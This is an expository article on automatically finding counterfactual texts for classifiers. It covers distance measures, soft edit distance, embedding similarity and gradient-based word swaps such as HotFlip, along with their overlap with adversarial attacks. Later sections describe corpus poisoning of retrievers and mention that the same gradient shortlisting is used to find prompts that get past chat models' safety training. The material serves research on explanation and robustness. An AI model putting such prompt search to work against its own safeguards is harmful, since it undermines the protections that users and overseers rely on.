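# Searching discrete text for counterfactuals: distance, gradients, word substitution and latent-space search

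## Counterfactual texts and the search for them

A counterfactual text differs as little as possible from a given text but receives a different label from a classifier. A classifier is a model that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "a good film with a slow start" positive, and replacing only "good" with "bad" changes the label to negative. Then "a bad film with a slow start" is a counterfactual for the original.

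Researchers use such pairs to explain single predictions, detect unfair treatment of minority groups, and supply extra training examples that make a classifier more robust, according to *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, a review of 66 studies by Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024). People can write counterfactuals by hand, but the work is slow, so researchers are interested in automatic search. The survey cites a 2019 project in which writing and checking one text took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80.

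Explaining decisions this way became popular through the legal question of what a company owes a person whom an algorithm has turned down. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling that person what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. The explanation should describe the situation nearest to the facts that has the other outcome, an idea they took from the philosophical notion of a "closest possible world". David Martens and Foster Provost had already done something similar for text by looking for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page "adult", though their procedure could only delete words.

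### The formal problem

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search as a minimisation under a condition:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original text and x′ is a candidate. The target classifier f is the model whose label the search tries to change, and y′ is the desired label, which must differ from f(x). The function d measures the distance between the two texts. A common choice is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Counted in words, the edit distance between the two film phrases is 1.

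Optimisation methods often cope badly with a hard condition, so many researchers fold it into the quantity they minimise:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · loss(f(x′), y′)

The loss is large when the classifier gives y′ a low probability and falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability. The factor λ (lambda) sets the trade-off between a small distance and a low loss.

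An example with invented numbers shows why λ must be chosen carefully. Suppose the classifier gives the original phrase a 10% probability of being negative, and "a bad film with a slow start" 95%. The objective is 0 + 2.30λ for the original and 1 + 0.05λ for the edited phrase. When λ is below about 0.44, the original has the lowest objective, so the search returns it unchanged. A very large λ can favor unnecessary edits. If "a bad film with a dull start" reaches 99.9%, its objective is 2 + 0.001λ, which is the lowest of the three once λ passes about 20. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the classifier's output is close enough to the target. Some authors multiply the distance by λ instead, so a large λ has the opposite effect.

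A counterfactual should be valid, close to the original and fluent. The condition f(x′) = y′ expresses validity and the distance expresses closeness, but neither formula includes fluency. The phrase "a good worst film with a slow start" is one insertion away from the original and might well receive a negative label, but nobody would write it. Researchers therefore add a fluency term to the sum, restrict the edits, or discard clumsy results afterwards.

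*iFlip* (2026), a method that refines counterfactuals over several rounds, reports the usual measure for each requirement: the share of texts whose label flips, the similarity between vectors that represent the original and the counterfactual, and perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model gives to each successive token, so jumbled words score higher than ordinary prose.

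Meeting one of these requirements can make another harder to meet. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) measured this on tabular records about people's income. When the researchers asked language models for counterfactuals to the models' own predictions, 97% on average were valid. When they asked for minimal counterfactuals, validity fell to 36%, although those that did flip the prediction stayed closer to the original than before. "Minimal" is also used more loosely in practice than in the formula. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses it to mean that a text preserves more of the original, and explicitly does not claim that the result is the closest counterfactual in all of natural language.

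### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Attackers use almost the same search to find adversarial examples, which are inputs close to a real one that a model gets wrong, such as a slightly altered spam message that passes a filter. The two literatures developed separately, and their overlapping terms cause confusion. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two by closeness and mislabeling. A counterfactual must be at least as close to the original input x as any other input with a different label, so several may tie. An adversarial example need only be within a distance ε (epsilon) that the attacker chooses, but the classifier must give it a different label from the one a competent human would give.

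Suppose now that the sentiment classifier is faulty and labels all three of the following texts negative.

| Text | Word edits | Reader's label | Counterfactual? | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bad film with a slow start | 1 | negative | yes | no |
| a decent film with a slow start | 1 | positive | yes, tied for closest | yes, if ε is above 1 |
| a decent movie with a slow opening | 3 | positive | no | yes, if ε is above 3 |

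Replacing "good" with "bad" changes what the phrase means, so the classifier's new label is correct, and the change is useful as an explanation but not as an attack. Replacing "good" with "decent" leaves the phrase mildly favourable, so the negative label is a mistake. Usage varies on whether this second change counts as a counterfactual. Wang and colleagues hold that a counterfactual should ideally change the human label along with the model's, which would exclude "decent". Freiesleben's definition of a counterfactual ignores the human label, so it includes "decent".

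An explanation should use the closest possible counterfactual because readers may mistake any unnecessary change for a cause. Freiesleben describes a loan applicant who receives an alternative that differs from her own record in the relevant features and also in gender. She will take gender for a cause, even though it may have had no influence on the model. Similarly, changing both "good" to "bad" and "film" to "movie" in the film phrase would wrongly suggest that "film" mattered. An attacker does not need to avoid this confusion and may even prefer a more distant text, because adversarial examples that lie well past the point where the label changes tend to fool other models too.

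Some researchers question the distinction between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", and Browne and Swift argue that the two are formally equivalent because both solve the minimisation above. Browne and Swift think they differ only in the meaning of the parts that change. Income explains a refused loan, for example, but the redness of one pixel doesn't explain a label, even if changing that pixel flipped it. They count characters, like pixels, as raw data with little meaning of their own. By that reasoning, a changed word would count as an explanation, while a changed letter would explain much less.

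A mathematical result gives the equivalence view some support. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compare methods from both fields on classifiers that behave linearly near x, where the label changes when the score s(x) = w·x + b crosses zero. With suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues and an attack called DeepFool both move x by −s(x)·w/‖w‖², the shortest step to the boundary. The analysis concerns tabular data, where such a step is possible.

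Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. Changing "good" to "bad" still flips its label, so counterfactuals exist, but there are no adversarial examples because the classifier makes no mistakes. The argument holds even where the two kinds of method return identical points. The formula does not include the human label, so identical outputs show only that the formula is not enough to distinguish the two. Someone who runs the search on a real classifier may get "bad" or "decent", and has to read the result to know which kind it is. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) summarise Freiesleben as defining adversarial examples as the misclassified subset of counterfactuals. This is slightly too simple, because a misclassified text can be close enough for an attacker without being the closest (see the last row of the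 table).

### Tokens, gradients and access to the model

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. Software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each of which may be a character, a word or a piece of a word. A one-hot vector represents each token with a 1 at its vocabulary entry and a 0 everywhere else. As *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes, the model then looks the token up in a table and retrieves its embedding, a vector of real numbers learned in training. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same result, because the 1 selects the token's row. All later computation starts from the embeddings.

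If each word of the film phrase is one token and the vocabulary has 30,000 entries, there are about 210,000 ways to replace one token and about 19 billion ways to replace two. Trying all the single-token replacements is feasible, though it takes a while. For longer texts or more edits, the search needs some indication of which changes are promising.

For a continuous input, the gradient supplies this indication. It is a vector with one entry for each input number, and each entry measures how fast the loss changes when that number rises slightly and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes every entry. To make the label y′ more likely, the searcher moves the input slightly against the gradient of the loss for y′.

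Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals, known as the white-box setting, which the searcher may not have. In the black-box setting, the searcher can only send texts to the target classifier, and each call is a query. If the classifier returns scores, the searcher can still measure progress. For example, replacing "good" with "decent" may lower the probability of "positive" from 90% to 70%, which suggests that this position matters. In the hard-label setting, the classifier returns only the label, which is "positive" both before and after the replacement, so the searcher learns only that the label has not flipped. Guo and colleagues point out that most black-box attacks on text models at the time relied on scores. Freiesleben observes that the explanation literature tends to assume less access to the model than the attack literature does, although one would expect people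 who explain models to have full access and attackers to have little.

Gradient methods work on images almost without adaptation, because a pixel is a number that can rise or fall by a tiny amount and the result is still an image as long as the number stays within its permitted range. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel value of a photograph by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and a classifier that had labelled the image a panda now labelled it a gibbon. They used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The effects of such small changes add up: in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels while each single change stays invisible. Flipping the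 label is therefore easy, but as Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, standard gradient methods on images tend to produce these imperceptible adversarial examples, and counterfactual images that mean something to a viewer remain hard to make.

Counterfactuals are hard to search for in text. Short of a misspelling, even the smallest edit to a seven-word phrase changes one word in seven, and any reader can see it. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, give two reasons for the difficulty. First, it is unclear how to measure the distance between two discrete objects such as sentences. Guo and colleagues note that inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. Second, a search cannot follow a gradient through inputs that jump from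 one word to the next. It can use the gradient for the embeddings instead, but a step along that gradient usually ends at a vector that matches no word.

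## Measuring the distance between two texts

Edit distance, the usual measure of how far a candidate lies from the original, can count characters, words or any other tokens.

Let T[i, j] be the edit distance between the first i tokens of one text and the first j tokens of the other. Reducing i tokens to an empty text takes i deletions, and building j tokens from an empty text takes j insertions, so T[i, 0] = i and T[0, j] = j. Every other value follows from three neighbours:

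T[i, j] = min( T[i−1, j] + 1, T[i, j−1] + 1, T[i−1, j−1] + c )

Here c is 0 if token i of the first text equals token j of the second, and 1 if they differ. The options inside the minimum correspond to a deletion, an insertion, and a pairing of the two tokens, which costs a substitution when they differ. Dynamic programming stores these partial answers in a table, so that a program works out each one only once. This is the table for turning "good" into "bad":

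| | (empty) | b | a | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The bottom right cell holds the answer, 3. One set of three edits is to change "g" to "b", change the first "o" to "a" and delete the second "o".

By the same recursion, "food" is 1 edit away from "good" and "fine" is 4 away. Here is what happens when such words go into the film phrase, "a good film with a slow start":

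| Edited phrase | Character edits | Word edits | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a food film with a slow start | 1 | 1 | makes little sense |
| a bad film with a slow start | 3 | 1 | reverses the verdict |
| a fine film with a slow start | 4 | 1 | almost none |
| not a good film with a slow start | 4 | 1 | reverses the verdict |
| an excellent film with a slow start | 10 | 2 | strengthens the verdict |

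When distance is counted in characters, the word that makes little sense ranks closest, the opposite second, and the near-synonym behind both, so the ranking does not match how close the phrases are in meaning. Counting in words puts the first four phrases at the same distance.

### The cost of computing it

The time to fill in the table grows with the product of the two lengths, so doubling both texts quadruples the work. This is still very little work for texts of ordinary length. Comparing two seven-word phrases word by word takes 64 cells, while a neural classifier with 100 million weights needs roughly a billion arithmetic operations to label one of them. The comparison can be even faster for counterfactuals because they are close to the original by design. *Edit Distance Approximation* (Gorbachev, 2026) cites an algorithm by Landau and Vishkin whose running time grows only as N + k²,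 where N is the total length of the texts and k is their distance.

Quadratic time becomes a problem for very long strings. Backurs and Indyk (2015), in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, cite an estimate that aligning the human and mouse genomes with the table would take about 95 years. The fastest exact algorithm they knew of took O(n²/log² n) time, barely better than quadratic. They also gave a reason why nobody had found a truly subquadratic algorithm, one that runs in O(n^(2−δ)) time for some fixed δ > 0.

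Backurs and Indyk start from the Orthogonal Vectors problem. Given two sets of N vectors made of 0s and 1s, the task is to decide whether some vector from the first set and some vector from the second are orthogonal, meaning they never have a 1 in the same position. Backurs and Indyk turn each coordinate of each vector into a short string. For the first set, 0 becomes 0111 and 1 becomes 0001; for the second set, 0 becomes 0011 and 1 becomes 1111. The edit distance between a string from the first set and one from the second is 3 if both coordinates are 1, and 1 otherwise. They then join the short strings, with padding between them, into two long strings whose edit distance is below a certain threshold exactly when an orthogonal pair exists. A truly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance would therefore solve Orthogonal Vectors much faster than any known algorithm.

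It would also have refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each contain k variables. According to SETH, for large k, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all 2^n assignments to n variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted SETH with algorithms that solve k-SAT in time 2^(o(n)) for every fixed k.

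The barrier for edit distance still stands because it also rests on the weaker Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, which states that no truly subquadratic algorithm exists for the Orthogonal Vectors problem. Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would refute SETH, but nobody has turned the new k-SAT algorithms into a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors. As Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives the same barrier from a different assumption about formulas whose clauses grow longer as the number of variables rises. The guarantee for OpenAI's algorithm covers only clauses of fixed length, so it does not apply to these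 formulas.

The results above concern exact distances, but edit distance can also be approximated. Gorbachev notes that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI gave a randomised algorithm that approximates it within a factor of 1 + ε in time N^(1+o(1)), close to linear. With ε at 0.01, the answer is within 1% of the true distance. This improved on Gorbachev's own result from four days earlier, which guaranteed a factor of 3 in subquadratic time. Edit distance is therefore easy to compute for short texts and can be approximated well for long ones.

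### What the count leaves out

The distance is hard to use to guide a search. All the single-word substitutions in the film phrase are at distance 1, as are about 240,000 insertions, so the distance alone can't rank them. It also has no derivative, because two texts can't differ by a fraction of an edit. A gradient method applied to d(x, x′) + λ · loss can therefore get a slope only from the loss, if at all.

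String edit distance does not measure differences in meaning, as the film phrases show. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, reject it for this reason and measure distance in the latent space of a generative model. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, keep it as one part of a larger score. They divide the character distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. On this scale "food" scores 0.97, "bad" 0.90 and "fine" 0.86, so the ranking is still the wrong way round. Przybyła and colleagues find the character score useful for recognising changes that a reader may overlook, such as "ca||" for "call". They multiply it by a semantic score from BLEURT, a model that rates how similar two sentences are. They chose BLEURT partly because its training data include contradictions,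 so a small edit such as a negation should lower the score.

A distance measure should place "bad" far from "good" when the search is for an attack but close to it when the search is for a counterfactual, so a single score for similarity of meaning cannot do both.

Edit distance also ignores grammar. Changing "a good film with a slow start" to "a excellent film with a slow start" takes one word edit, but the correct version, with "an", takes two, so a search that minimises edit distance picks the ungrammatical one. According to Zhao and colleagues, most changes to a text may not leave a grammatical sentence. Edit distance is still exact and easy to check, which matters for proofs that no text within a given number of edits gets a different label.

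### A smooth edit distance

*Soft Edit Distance for Differentiable Comparison of Symbolic Sequences* (Ofitserov, Tsvetkov and Nazarov, 2019) introduces a differentiable version of edit distance. The paper represents a text as a matrix with one row for each position and one column for each vocabulary entry. In an ordinary text, every row is a one-hot vector. A row may also hold fractions that sum to 1, such as 0.7 for "good" and 0.3 for "bad". Such a row doesn't correspond to any written text, but it allows the matrix to change gradually.

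An alignment pairs some tokens of one text with tokens of the other, in order, and leaves the rest unpaired. Its cost R is the number of unpaired tokens plus, for each pair, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows. This half-sum is 0 for two equal tokens and 1 for two different ones. For the mixed row above and "good", it is 0.3. Ordinary edit distance is the lowest R that any alignment achieves. Soft edit distance (SED) replaces this minimum with a weighted average over all alignments:

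SED = Σ R · e^(τR) / Σ e^(τR)

The parameter τ (tau) is negative, so the alignments with the lowest totals receive the largest weights. Suppose one text is just the word "good" and the other just "bad". Pairing the words counts as 1, and leaving both unpaired counts as 2. The ordinary distance is 1, while the soft distance is 1.27 for τ = −1 and 1.02 for τ = −4. Because the average also includes the alignment that deletes a word and inserts it again, "good" is 0.24 away from itself for τ = −1. Ofitserov and colleagues correct this by subtracting the mean of each text's distance from itself, which reduces the distance between "good" and "bad" from 1.27 to 1.03.

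The number of alignments grows exponentially with length, but a recursion much like the one for ordinary edit distance avoids listing them. Let β[i, j] be the sum of the weights e^(τR) over all alignments of the first i and the first j tokens, and δ the half-sum for tokens i and j. Then

β[i, j] = (β[i−1, j] + β[i, j−1]) · e^τ + β[i−1, j−1] · (e^(τδ) − e^(2τ))

The first bracket covers alignments that leave at least one of the two last tokens unpaired. It double-counts those that leave both unpaired, and the term with e^(2τ) removes the extra count. A similar recursion gives the numerator, and both recursions are differentiable with respect to every entry of the matrices.

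Ofitserov and colleagues measured how well the soft distance predicts the ordinary one on random strings of DNA letters. The coefficient of determination, which is 1 for a perfect fit, rose from 0.49 at τ = −1 to 0.93 at −2 and 0.99 at −4. They then used gradient descent to find the sequences at the centre of two noisy clusters. The method recovered at least 95% of the centres exactly for sequences of length 10 and 40 to 50% for length 30, although the rest were usually a few edits off. Each DNA letter was represented by a row of four entries, while a row for an English word would have tens of thousands.

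The other faults remain. Any two different one-hot rows are equally far apart, so "good" is as far from "fine" as from "bad" or "food", and the distance still ignores grammar. A gradient search also produces a matrix, which has to be converted back into text. Ofitserov and colleagues take the largest entry in each row, which turns the row with 0.7 for "good" and 0.3 for "bad" back into "good". Since the matrix has a fixed number of rows, the gradient cannot add or remove a word.

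### Weighted edits and embeddings

One way to make edit distance reflect meaning is to give each edit its own weight. Gorbachev describes this weighted version, which researchers use because some typing errors and some mutations are more likely than others. The weights replace the 1s in the recursion, and filling the table still takes quadratic time. If replacing "good" with "fine" had a weight of 0.2 and replacing it with "bad" had a weight of 1, "fine" would be closer to "good" than "bad" is. But someone has to supply the weights, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs. A fixed weight also can't change with context, though "fine" is close to "good" in "a fine film" and not in "a parking fine".

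Word embeddings could supply the weights automatically, since words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, but antonyms tend to have similar vectors too. Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words occur, and antonyms occur in almost the same contexts, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart and pulls synonyms together after training, but it needs existing lists of both.

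Instead of comparing words one at a time, an encoder can turn each whole text into a single vector. The usual score is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two texts' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Unlike edit distance, it can take any value in between and is differentiable with respect to the encoder's input embeddings.

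Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how such scores treat negation. In one example, human raters gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a paraphrase a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence nearer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. Cao then negated sentences from a standard collection of rated pairs. The original was nearer to its negation than to the other sentence in the pair in 99.27% of cases when that other sentence was unrelated, and in about 23% when it was a close paraphrase.

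The first of these percentages is less serious than it looks, because a sentence and its negation do share a topic, and Cao notes that the human rating scale is itself mainly about topic. The second is more serious for anyone who wants to tell a paraphrase from a reversal. Cao improved the results without retraining the models by giving more weight to the dimensions of the vector that best separate paraphrases from negations.

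*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an even stranger example, in which two long sentences about research grants differ only in "may be" and "may very well be". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, but negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

A likely explanation is that cosine similarity depends more on wording than on meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a software check meant to raise an alarm when rewriting an instruction changes its meaning. The alarm goes off when similarity falls below 0.60, but changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left it at 0.9608. The check caught none of the 56 changes in meaning. The threshold was too low, since even the lowest of the 56 scored 0.832, but no other threshold would have worked well either. The score did worst on changes of quantity and on weakened obligations, such as "should"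 for "must", and came closer to chance on negations.

Frias traces the problem to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In his test texts, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements about 6%. By the same measure, the "good" and "bad" versions of the film phrase share five of seven words, or 71%. With these naturally worded reversals and restatements, most encoders rated every reversal as more similar to its original than every restatement.

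The result changed when he compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best encoders then gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79 to 90% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The encoder in the audited software stayed near chance. The test had only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap. Still, the result is encouraging for searches that replace single words, because their candidates all share nearly the same number of words with the original. A good encoder may therefore be able to rank "fine" above "bad", even though a fixed threshold would accept both.

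### Comparing token by token

A single vector for a whole text can easily hide a small change. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced a finer comparison that uses a language model to compute an embedding for each token in its context, matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, and averages the cosine similarities. Because the embeddings depend on context, the score can change when words are reordered. On pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", BERTScore became only slightly worse at identifying true paraphrases, while other automatic scores declined more.

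Antonyms remain difficult because the contexts of the two tokens are nearly identical. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), translations with one error that reversed the sentiment still had an average BERTScore of 0.85. A high score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because Cao found that some encoders give even unrelated sentences a cosine between 0.6 and 1. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports further substitutions that barely lower BERTScore, including "a" for "an", one number for another, and "he" for "she".

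Other metrics do no better by default. *DEMETR* (2022) compares how much different metrics' scores change when one error is deliberately added to a translation, and BERTScore was the most sensitive of them to negations and antonyms. Training on negation can help. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) presents NegBLEURT, a version of BLEURT trained further on negated sentences. It is more sensitive than BERTScore to both kinds of error, even though the extra data consist mainly of simple negated verbs.

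### Adding a term for fluency

None of these scores directly measures whether a text is well formed. A search can add perplexity for that purpose:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · loss(f(x′), y′) + μ · log perplexity(x′)

The factor μ (mu) sets how much fluency counts. A language model gives "excellent" a much higher probability after "an" than after "a", so the fluency term can outweigh the extra edit that the correct phrase needs. The fluency term cannot replace the distance, because perplexity does not depend on the original text. "A bad film with a slow start" is as fluent as the phrase it came from, but a sentence on an unrelated subject, such as train times, can be equally fluent.

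Perplexity is also an average, so one clumsy word raises it less in a longer text. Suppose a language model gives every token of a text a probability of 1 in 20, which makes the perplexity 20. An edit then lowers the probability of one token by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged. The perplexity rises to about 54 if the text has seven tokens, but only to about 21 if it has 100. Ordinary variation between texts can easily hide an increase that small.

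## Using gradients to choose tokens

A distance and a fluency score can rank texts that a search has already produced, but they don't help much in choosing which of the 210,000 single-token replacements in the film phrase to try first. The gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the embeddings is more promising, although a step along it almost never lands exactly on a word's embedding. A vocabulary of 30,000 words occupies only 30,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the other points correspond to no text.

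To illustrate the problem, suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with "good" at (1, 0), "fine" at (0.9, 0.3) and "bad" at (−1, 0.5). The classifier labels the film phrase positive, and the search tries to raise the loss for that label. Most of the methods below began as attacks, so they raise the loss for the original label instead of lowering the loss for y′. With only two labels, both push the classifier toward y′. The gradient of the loss at "good" is (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

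A step of 0.1 along the gradient leads to (0.92, 0.06). No word has that embedding, and the nearest is still "good", 0.1 away, while "fine" is 0.24 away, so rounding to the nearest word undoes the step. A search that rounds after every step would repeat this step forever, because the gradient at "good" doesn't change. After a step of length t, the squared distance is t² to "good" and t² − 0.52t + 0.10 to "fine", so only steps longer than 0.10/0.52, or about 0.19, can round to "fine". Rounding to "bad" takes a step of about 1.27.

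Longer steps reach other words, but rounding to the nearest word then loses much of the gain. A step of length 1 ends at (0.2, 0.6), where the gradient predicts a rise in loss of 1. The nearest word is "fine", for which the same gradient predicts a rise of only 0.26. The classifier may well give the label "negative" at (0.2, 0.6) and "positive" at the word.

### Matching directions instead of points

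Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, met this obstacle when they adapted image attacks to text. They attacked a recurrent network that classified film reviews, reading one word at a time, with a dictionary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 128 coordinates. To replace a word, they subtracted its embedding from that of each dictionary word and chose the word for which the signs of the difference matched the most signs of the gradient, rather than moving the embedding and then looking for the nearest word. They replaced words one at a time until the label changed.

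The procedure flipped the label of each of 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words. The classifier was fairly easy to fool, since it labelled only 78% of unseen reviews correctly. The edits were also crude. Replacing "I" with "Excellent" in "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" changed the label to positive. Papernot and colleagues left grammatical correctness to future work.

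Signs also don't show how far a word lies in the chosen direction. In the two-dimensional example, the difference from "good" is (−0.1, 0.3) for "fine" and (−2, 0.5) for "bad". Both differences have the same signs as the gradient, so the two words tie under this rule.

### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the whole gradient to score each possible swap. Near an embedding e, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

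L(e + d) ≈ L(e) + g · d

where L is the loss, g its gradient at e, and d a change in the embedding. Swapping token a for token b changes the embedding by exactly e_b − e_a, so the estimated change in the loss is

score(a → b) = g · (e_b − e_a)

For "fine" the score is (−0.8)(−0.1) + (0.6)(0.3) = 0.26, and for "bad" it is (−0.8)(−2) + (0.6)(0.5) = 1.9. The search would therefore replace "good" with "bad", a word that the small steps never came near. It needs no rounding because every candidate is already a word.

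Ebrahimi and colleagues instead write the score as the derivative of the loss with respect to entry b of the one-hot vector minus the derivative with respect to entry a. The two versions agree because the derivative for entry b equals g · e_b. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the version with embeddings to find tokens that would spoil a text for training a copycat model.

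The method is fast because the gradient g does not depend on b. After one forward pass and one backward pass, scoring each swap takes only a dot product. With 768-coordinate embeddings, scoring all 210,000 swaps in the film phrase takes about 160 million multiplications, less work than running a classifier with 100 million weights once. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that without the approximation, the search would need a forward pass for every possible swap.

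One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip uses a beam search to chain several. At each step, the search keeps the b most promising partly edited texts, computes a fresh gradient for each and adds another flip. A chain's score is the sum of its flips' scores, each computed from the text as it stood at that step. A search for three flips with a beam width of 10 takes about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Computing every loss exactly would take about six million forward passes for the film phrase. Even so, *White-to-Black* (2019) objects that the amount of computation grows with the beam width and the number of steps, and that the search starts from scratch on each text. It instead trains a separate model on examples that HotFlip has produced.

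The same score can be used for inserting and deleting characters. Inserting a letter moves every later letter of the word one place to the right, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat the insertion as a series of flips and add up their scores. They divide the total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, so that a series doesn't score higher merely because it is longer.

### What HotFlip achieved

Ebrahimi and colleagues aimed HotFlip mainly at classifiers that read text character by character. They tested it on short news items in four categories and allowed only edits that produced a non-word, since readers can usually tell which word a misspelling stands for. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%).

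With a beam width of 10 and at most 10% of the characters changed, the search caused errors with at least 90% confidence in more than 90% of the items. When 50% confidence was enough, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. The edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy at naming the category fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

The texts HotFlip produces were also useful as training data. Training on them reduced the success rate of the beam search from 98% to 69%, while training on embeddings with added noise, which correspond to no real text, reduced it only to 87%. For speed, the researchers generated the training texts by applying all the best flips at once after a single backward pass, which ignores how one flip changes the effect of another. This made the attack weaker than the beam search, and they give this as the main reason the success rate stayed so high.

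Swapping words produced far fewer adversarial examples. The classifier judged sentences from film reviews. To keep the meaning of each sentence, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out stop words (such as "the" and "of") and other forms of the same word. With one or two swaps, they found 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one of them, "wonderful" replaced "nice" in a scathing remark, and the stronger praise misled the classifier.

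Much of this low number is due to the constraints, which were made for an attack and exclude obvious counterfactuals. In the two-dimensional example, they would allow replacing "good" with "fine", which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it, but not with "bad", which has a similarity of −0.89 but a score seven times as high as that of "fine".

*Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) used HotFlip to find counterfactuals, changing at most 15% of the tokens. With the settings its inventors suggested, HotFlip failed on 19–37% of texts, depending on the test. Tuning the parameters and the search procedure reduced the failure rate to 2–7%. Both versions used the same kind of estimate for their scores, so the search built around those scores matters a great deal. Neither version checks whether the new word is plausible in its context.

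### How well the scores predict the loss

The first-order estimate is exact only for infinitely small changes, and its error grows roughly with the square of the distance. In the example, "fine" is 0.32 away from "good" and "bad" is 2.06 away, so the same curvature distorts the score of "bad" more than 40 times as much. If the second derivative of the loss is −0.8 in every direction, the true rise is the score minus 0.4 times the squared distance, or 0.22 for "fine" and 0.20 for "bad". "Fine" therefore raises the loss slightly more, even though its score is only 0.26 and the score of "bad" is 1.9.

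*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the estimated ranking of swaps with the true one for dense retrievers, which are models that turn queries and documents into vectors so that a search engine can match them. The gradient identified the best token 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. The scores are very informative, since a random guess from the vocabulary would be right once in 30,000 attempts, but a search that accepts the highest score will usually miss the best swap.

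The usual remedy is to use the scores to shortlist tokens, then compute the true loss for each token on the shortlist. Attackers of chat models use the same method to find prompts that get round safety training. Su and colleagues, who check 150 candidates in each round, found that taking the five highest-scoring tokens at each of 30 positions worked better than taking 150 at one random position. On one retriever, this raised their attack's success rate by 15 and 17 percentage points on two collections of questions.

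*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) uses the filter to find the reverse of a counterfactual, a text whose meaning has changed but whose label has not. Such texts help train dialogue systems to recognise requests they cannot handle. The method replaces the most important word of a request with a random word that has a sufficiently different meaning and is among the 1% of the vocabulary that should raise the loss least. It then queries the classifier and discards the text if the label has changed.

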